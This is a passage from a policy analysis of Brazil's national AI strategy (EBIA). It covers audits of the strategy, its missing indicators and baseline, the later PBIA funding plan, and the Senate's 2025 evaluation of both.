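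Gaspar and Mendonça also accused the ministry of using research selectively. EBIA cites a study of facial recognition in Brazil by the Igarapé Institute, a security think tank. According to them, the study concluded that video surveillance does little to reduce crime and that the authorities had been collecting detailed personal data even before Brazil had a general data protection law. EBIA does not make either conclusion clear.

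The finding about crime matters most for the choice between regulating facial recognition and suspending it. A government might reasonably accept some errors and concentrate on supervision if the technology caught many dangerous offenders, but the case for a moratorium is stronger if its effect on crime is small, because the benefit then does much less to justify wrongful arrests. EBIA discusses the harm at length but leaves out evidence that the benefit might be slight, so its readers could not compare the two.

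The civil society groups Idec, ITS Rio and Data Privacy Brasil sent their consultation papers before EBIA existed. The papers are therefore evidence of what the groups wanted from a strategy, and they don't assess the one the ministry published.

### The defence that EBIA was only a guide

The main defence of EBIA, based on the ministry's own description, is that critics judged a statement of direction as if it were a work plan. In its slides, the MCTI says the strategy is meant to guide the actions of the Brazilian state, and the Senado Federal also treats it as a guiding document. The text allows for its objectives to be developed into specific actions later.

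AI was changing quickly, and the science ministry had no power to set targets for other ministries. A broad document that they could all accept might have been a sensible first step, with the details to follow once each had agreed to its share of the work. That would excuse the general wording of the objectives, the lack of an end date, and the science ministry's decision to settle the committee's rules a few months after publication.

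But the ministry's own text, published in the Diário Oficial da União (2021), the official gazette, calls EBIA a public policy that must be constantly monitored, evaluated and adjusted. That is why the TCU applied its standards for public policies. A strategy meant to be revised also needs indicators and review dates more than a fixed one does, because they help show when a revision is due. The auditors pointed the MCTI to the example of Germany, which published its AI strategy in 2018 and issued a progress report and update in 2020.

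Defending the EBIA as a guide, with details to follow, does not answer the criticism about its missing baseline. A baseline is best recorded before a policy begins. Officials can sometimes reconstruct one from old statistics, but only if someone collected the right figures. The weak evidence and the copied passage are faults whether the document is a guide or a plan. Leaving the details on facial recognition until later was also a problem, because the police were already using it to make arrests.

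The defence also depends on the details arriving, and in December 2023 the ministry was still looking for suitable indicators.

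## What was done, and the funded plan that followed, 2021 to 2026

The fullest official account of EBIA's first year is the MCTI's 61-page progress report, which was already a year out of date when it appeared in December 2022. Its longest chapter covers progress on the strategic actions, but most of the entries describe work that had not yet started: who would coordinate an action, what the group might do first, and how the outcome could be measured.

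The progress report lists 29 meetings of the subcommittees in 2021, 12 of them on research.

| Axis | Meetings listed | A priority for 2022 | A proposed indicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislation, regulation and ethical use | 2 | Write recommendations for ethical AI | None |
| AI governance | 1 | Create an AI observatory | None |
| International aspects | None | Compile an annual report on international initiatives | None |
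| Education | 5 | Propose advanced AI options for the school curriculum | Number of schools offering advanced computing subjects |
| Workforce and training | 4 | Expand degree courses in AI | Course proposals submitted and approved |
| Research, development, innovation and entrepreneurship | 12 | Define priority areas for investment | Number of new funding schemes with AI as a priority |
| Use in productive sectors | 2 | Foster AI start-ups | Number of new AI start-ups |
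| Use in public administration | 1 | Stimulate federal use of AI | Use of AI in "XX" public services |
| Public security | 2 | Stimulate data protection impact reports | Percentage of each initiative carried out |

Six of the nine groups proposed indicators, more than EBIA itself had. But none had a current value and hardly any had a target, so the ministry was listing activities rather than measuring results. Some would also have been misleading. For the action on bringing AI into schools while respecting children's rights, the group proposed counting the schools that had adopted AI, a number that could rise even if the schools ignored those rights. The public security indicator would have measured whether the group finished its own tasks, not whether police made fewer wrongful arrests.

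The closest thing to a baseline for judging later progress is the CGEE's count of academic publications, but it would be a poor one. In December 2021 the CGEE found 17,800 AI records by researchers at Brazilian institutions, covering 2013 to 2022. The yearly number peaked in 2018 at a little over 1,400, and even ten years at that rate would total only about 14,000. The ministry acknowledged that records might overlap, which may explain the gap, and it presented the count only as a demonstration of method.

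In its conclusion, the MCTI refers to gains in efficiency "already verified" under EBIA, but it supplies no figures for them.

### The target of 12 services

The subcommittee on public administration proposed dropping the number and the date from the 12-services target. Instead, the government would "stimulate" the adoption of AI in its processes and services. The subcommittee's proposed indicators left the numbers blank, as in "XX%" annual growth in adoption. Its first task was to list existing uses of AI.

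The progress report came out in the month the deadline expired, but it contains no count of services using AI, so EBIA's official record does not establish whether the government met its target of 12. It may well have done, because the TCU had found 75 federal organisations with at least a pilot project in 2021. But a pilot is not a working public service, and the ministry should have been able to say whether the target was met.

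The same group put six other actions on hold until it could agree on them with the digital government secretariat in the Ministry of Economy. They included two of EBIA's more useful protections: impact assessments for AI that directly affects citizens and a quick way to handle complaints about automated decisions.

### Programmes that EBIA adopted

The most substantial work in the progress report is a set of applied AI research centres, which the ministry lists alongside FAPESP, the São Paulo state research foundation. The planned funding was R$160 million for eight centres, or R$20 million each over up to ten years. Over the full ten years, each centre would receive about R$1 million a year from public funds and the same from companies.

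Published counts of these centres differ, partly because they refer to different dates. The ministry planned eight, its progress report lists six as of December 2021, and later reports give ten or eleven. The difference between ten and eleven may depend on whether centres outside the ministry's programme are counted. The progress report also mentions three AI centres backed by Rio de Janeiro's research foundation, one backed by the foundation in Goiás, and an agricultural AI centre at the State University of Londrina.

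The centres did not result from EBIA. The ministry had already costed them in slides based on figures from April 2021, the month it published the strategy. Its AI innovation network with Embrapii was also in place in time to join the governance committee that May.

The MCTI runs the IA² programme with Softex, an organisation that promotes the software industry. In the progress report, the ministry describes IA² as an existing policy with which EBIA's actions on start-ups should align, but does not give its budget or results. The subcommittee on productive sectors acknowledged that work on start-ups was going on "in other fronts", including talks about a call for AI projects from Finep, the federal innovation agency, and hoped that these efforts would converge with EBIA.

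Similarly, the Ministry of Education was preparing an AI course for teachers, from nursery to secondary level, on its existing training platform. The course closely matches EBIA's action on teacher training, but the progress report contains no evidence that EBIA prompted it. A strategy can help by bringing such programmes together, but in 2021 the MCTI had done little more than list them.

The AI observatory, one of the EBIA actions with a definite product, is a clearer success. The governance subcommittee made it a priority in 2021 and planned to collect data on AI adoption, research, training, jobs and regulation. The Brazilian Observatory of Artificial Intelligence opened three years later, in 2024, according to Pelissari, Suyama and colleagues (2025) in *Identifying relevant indicators for monitoring a National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*.

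### Choosing priorities in the research axis

EBIA's *Relatório de Atividades* (September 2023) is the research group's account of its seven actions. The first was to define priority areas for AI investment. The group held a two-day online workshop in August 2022 and then ran a public survey until December, asking people what problems their sectors faced and whether solutions existed. The survey received only 115 answers, from 12 of Brazil's 27 states (counting the Federal District), and the group admitted that they did not represent the country's regions evenly.

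The resulting priorities cover agriculture, health, education, the environment, energy, transport, public security, manufacturing and semiconductors, and digital government. The group suggested that information technology could be strategic too. These sectors make up too much of the economy for the list to help a minister decide what not to fund. The group also proposed four technologies for use across the sectors: language processing in Portuguese, machine learning, computer vision and robotics. The case for Portuguese is the most specific, because the workshop's participants had complained that there was little suitable data in the language for training models.

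The group concluded that before choosing priorities, Brazil needed a strategic goal for AI, perhaps in the form of a development plan, and should decide where it wanted to be in five or ten years. It also found that public and private investment was scattered among isolated initiatives. It proposed dedicated spending on computing, including supercomputers at a few centres of excellence, and either an independent agency linked to the MCTI or a council of ministers to set goals.

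These conclusions come from people who were carrying out EBIA. More than two years after the ministry published the strategy, its own research group thought Brazil still lacked a goal for AI.

The group was less careful with other criticism. Its summary repeats the passage that Chiarini and Silveira had traced the year before to a South Korean plan.

### The revision and the search for indicators

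In 2023, under a new government, the MCTI announced that it would revise EBIA with the CGEE's support. Pelissari and colleagues contributed to that work, which led to their paper on which indicators other countries used and how well those indicators fitted EBIA.

The study checked the AI strategies of 12 countries for 56 indicators from the CGEE. A thirteenth country, South Africa, had no strategy to check. The study classed each indicator as irrelevant, prevalent or highly prevalent by comparing the number of countries using it with the average and spread for the whole list. Only nine were highly prevalent. One of these, the AI skills that companies ask for in job advertisements, appeared in five countries' strategies.

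Five countries used indicators systematically: Germany, Argentina, Canada, South Korea and Mexico. From their strategies the researchers took 21 more indicators, for a final list of 30. Several of the additions concerned money, including public and private investment in AI research, which the CGEE's list had left out entirely. The omission was surprising because critics had been complaining about EBIA's lack of funds since 2021.

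In the second stage, Pelissari and colleagues matched the 30 indicators to EBIA's nine axes. They recorded only whether an indicator served the purpose of an axis or of at least one action in it, since checking every action by hand would have meant thousands of comparisons. EBIA's vertical axes are supposed to intersect with its cross-cutting ones, so that a question about AI in schools, say, is also a question about ethics. Most of the indicators did not fit any such intersection. Three did not fit any axis at all:

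- revenue from AI products and services;
- young or emerging AI research groups;
- the number of large high-performance computing centres for AI.

The lack of computing centres is the most serious of these gaps, because researchers cannot train large models without enough computing power, even if the country has good courses and ethics committees.

The more damaging finding was that EBIA's axes were so broad that other sets of indicators, including ones the researchers had rejected, could have fit just as well. The fit of the chosen indicators was therefore no evidence that the strategy was well designed. The researchers concluded that EBIA lacked a clear enough focus to guide decisions, and noted that it did not assign its actions to particular bodies. They recommended more precise objectives, goals and monitoring, regular sectoral forums, and perhaps a national AI conference.

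Their method has its own weakness, because it favours what other governments already count. The CGEE's list included public safety, but it came out as irrelevant because the other countries' strategies had nothing like it. In the researchers' final table, public security has just one indicator, "ethical pillars in AI". Yet this is the field where EBIA had the most concrete evidence of harm in Brazil. Numbers of wrongful arrests or false matches would be more useful there, whether or not Germany or Mexico publishes them.

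The revision does not appear to have produced a new EBIA. In December 2025 the Senate still treated the text under the 2021 ordinance as the national strategy, alongside a separate plan. Pelissari and colleagues, in their note on the revision, refer readers to the proposal for that plan. The work of revising EBIA seems to have gone into the plan instead.

### A plan with sums attached

The government proposed the Plano Brasileiro de Inteligência Artificial (PBIA) in July 2024 and published the final text in June 2025. It covers 2024 to 2028. Its five axes are:

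1. AI infrastructure and development;
2. dissemination, education and training;
3. AI to improve public services;
4. AI for business innovation;
5. support for regulation and governance.

The PBIA has 54 structural actions, each with a budget and goals. This addresses two of the main objections to EBIA, which gave costs for none of its 73 actions and a target for only one. The PBIA also has an end date. It makes computing a central subject, filling the largest gap that Pelissari and colleagues found. Public security no longer has its own axis.

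The plan also has better arrangements for monitoring. According to a presentation of the plan, *Plano Brasileiro de IA*, a working group led by the MCTI must monitor how the government carries out the plan, propose adjustments and draw up an annual work plan. It must also report every year to the executive committee of CIT Digital, the interministerial committee on digital transformation, and to the National Council of Science and Technology. The Casa Civil and the Ministry of Communications help manage the plan. The MCTI still cannot give orders to other ministries, but it now has a regular forum for raising problems with them.

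The headline figure of R$23.03 billion needs more caution, because it combines very different kinds of money.

| Source | Planned amount | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Credit | R$12.72 billion | 55% |
| FNDCT grants | R$5.57 billion | 24% |
| Annual federal budget, excluding FNDCT grants | R$2.90 billion | 13% |
| Other sources | R$1.84 billion | 8% |

More than half of the total is credit. Loans can pay for a factory's new software, but they are no use to a school or a police oversight body that has no income to repay them with. The amount lent will also depend on whether companies want to borrow. The FNDCT grants are closer to what critics of EBIA had in mind, and R$5.57 billion is a large sum for Brazilian research.

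The R$2.90 billion from the budget is a projection. According to a footnote in the presentation, the government must confirm the money in each year's budget and financial programming, so it still depends on Congress.

Some of the R$23.03 billion is also for work that was already under way. The Senado Federal evaluation lists the applied research centres among the things the PBIA will strengthen, and extra funds would still help them.

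These amounts are all planned and do not show how much the government has committed or spent. News reports put a package announced in August 2026 at R$2.2 billion or R$2.3 billion, roughly a tenth of the plan's total, but this announcement does not measure spending either. The working group's annual reports will be a better test if they compare payments and results with the sums and goals for each action.

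### The Senate's evaluation

Senate committees have to evaluate public policies in their field, and in 2025 the science committee chose AI. The rapporteur was Senator Marcos Pontes, who had signed both EBIA ordinances as minister. He was therefore evaluating his own strategy alongside the PBIA, a plan by the government that had replaced his. He belongs to the PL, former President Bolsonaro's party, so he may have had reasons to favor EBIA and criticize the PBIA. He also chaired the hearing on the PBIA, as the transcript in Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2025) shows.

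At the hearing on EBIA on 8 October, the committee heard from speakers from the MCTI, the public security information system, the data protection authority, Ipea, universities and industry. At a second hearing two weeks later, it heard from the acting science minister, officials from health, education and agriculture, and representatives of the CGEE and the national development bank.

The evaluation treats EBIA and the PBIA as two parts of one policy, with EBIA as the strategy and the PBIA as the means of carrying it out. Pontes assessed the documents and the evidence from the hearings using 36 questions grouped under nine criteria. The criteria cover objectives, monitoring, legal and institutional basis, participation, capacity, budgeting, coordination, risk management and accountability.

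He found that the policy partly met eight of the criteria and insufficiently met the one on risk management. That criterion covers whether the government identified risks while drafting the policy and made someone responsible for reducing them, and whether it has internal controls, stress tests and contingency plans. The criterion is reasonable for a plan that depends on loans, yearly budgets and fast-changing technology.

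Eight verdicts of "partly met" are harder to interpret because each gives a single mark to EBIA, which has no budget, and the PBIA, which has a large one. A joint mark hides this difference, the most important one between the two, and gives EBIA credit for some of the PBIA's strengths. Separate marks would have been more informative.

However, Pontes accepts in the evaluation that EBIA's diagnosis lacks a consolidated set of baseline indicators, much as the TCU's auditors had found, and that the policy still lacks quantified targets. This is strong support for the auditors, because Pontes signed the strategy as minister and had every reason to dispute their findings. It also weakens the case for the PBIA somewhat, since an action can have a budget and a goal without making clear how much improvement the government has promised.

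The committee approved the evaluation on 10 December 2025. According to Senado Federal's *Requerimento da Comissão de Ciência, Tecnologia, Inovação e Informática n° 7* (2025), it became Indication 94/2025 two days later, addressed to the president with suggestions for improving the national AI policy. The president does not have to act on an indication.

Pontes regarded Bill 2338/2023, which would regulate AI systems according to their risk, as the right place to define the minimum elements of a national AI policy. The Senate passed the bill in December 2024. Data Privacy Brasil (2025) reported that a special committee of the Chamber of Deputies held hearings in 2025, followed by seminars from 10 October. The bill was still awaiting the Chamber's decision in December 2025. That month, the president proposed a separate bill to create a national system for coordinating AI strategy, regulation,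 inspection and penalties. Marques Junior (2025), in *Indicação nº 121/2025*, sent this second bill to a lawyers' committee for an opinion.
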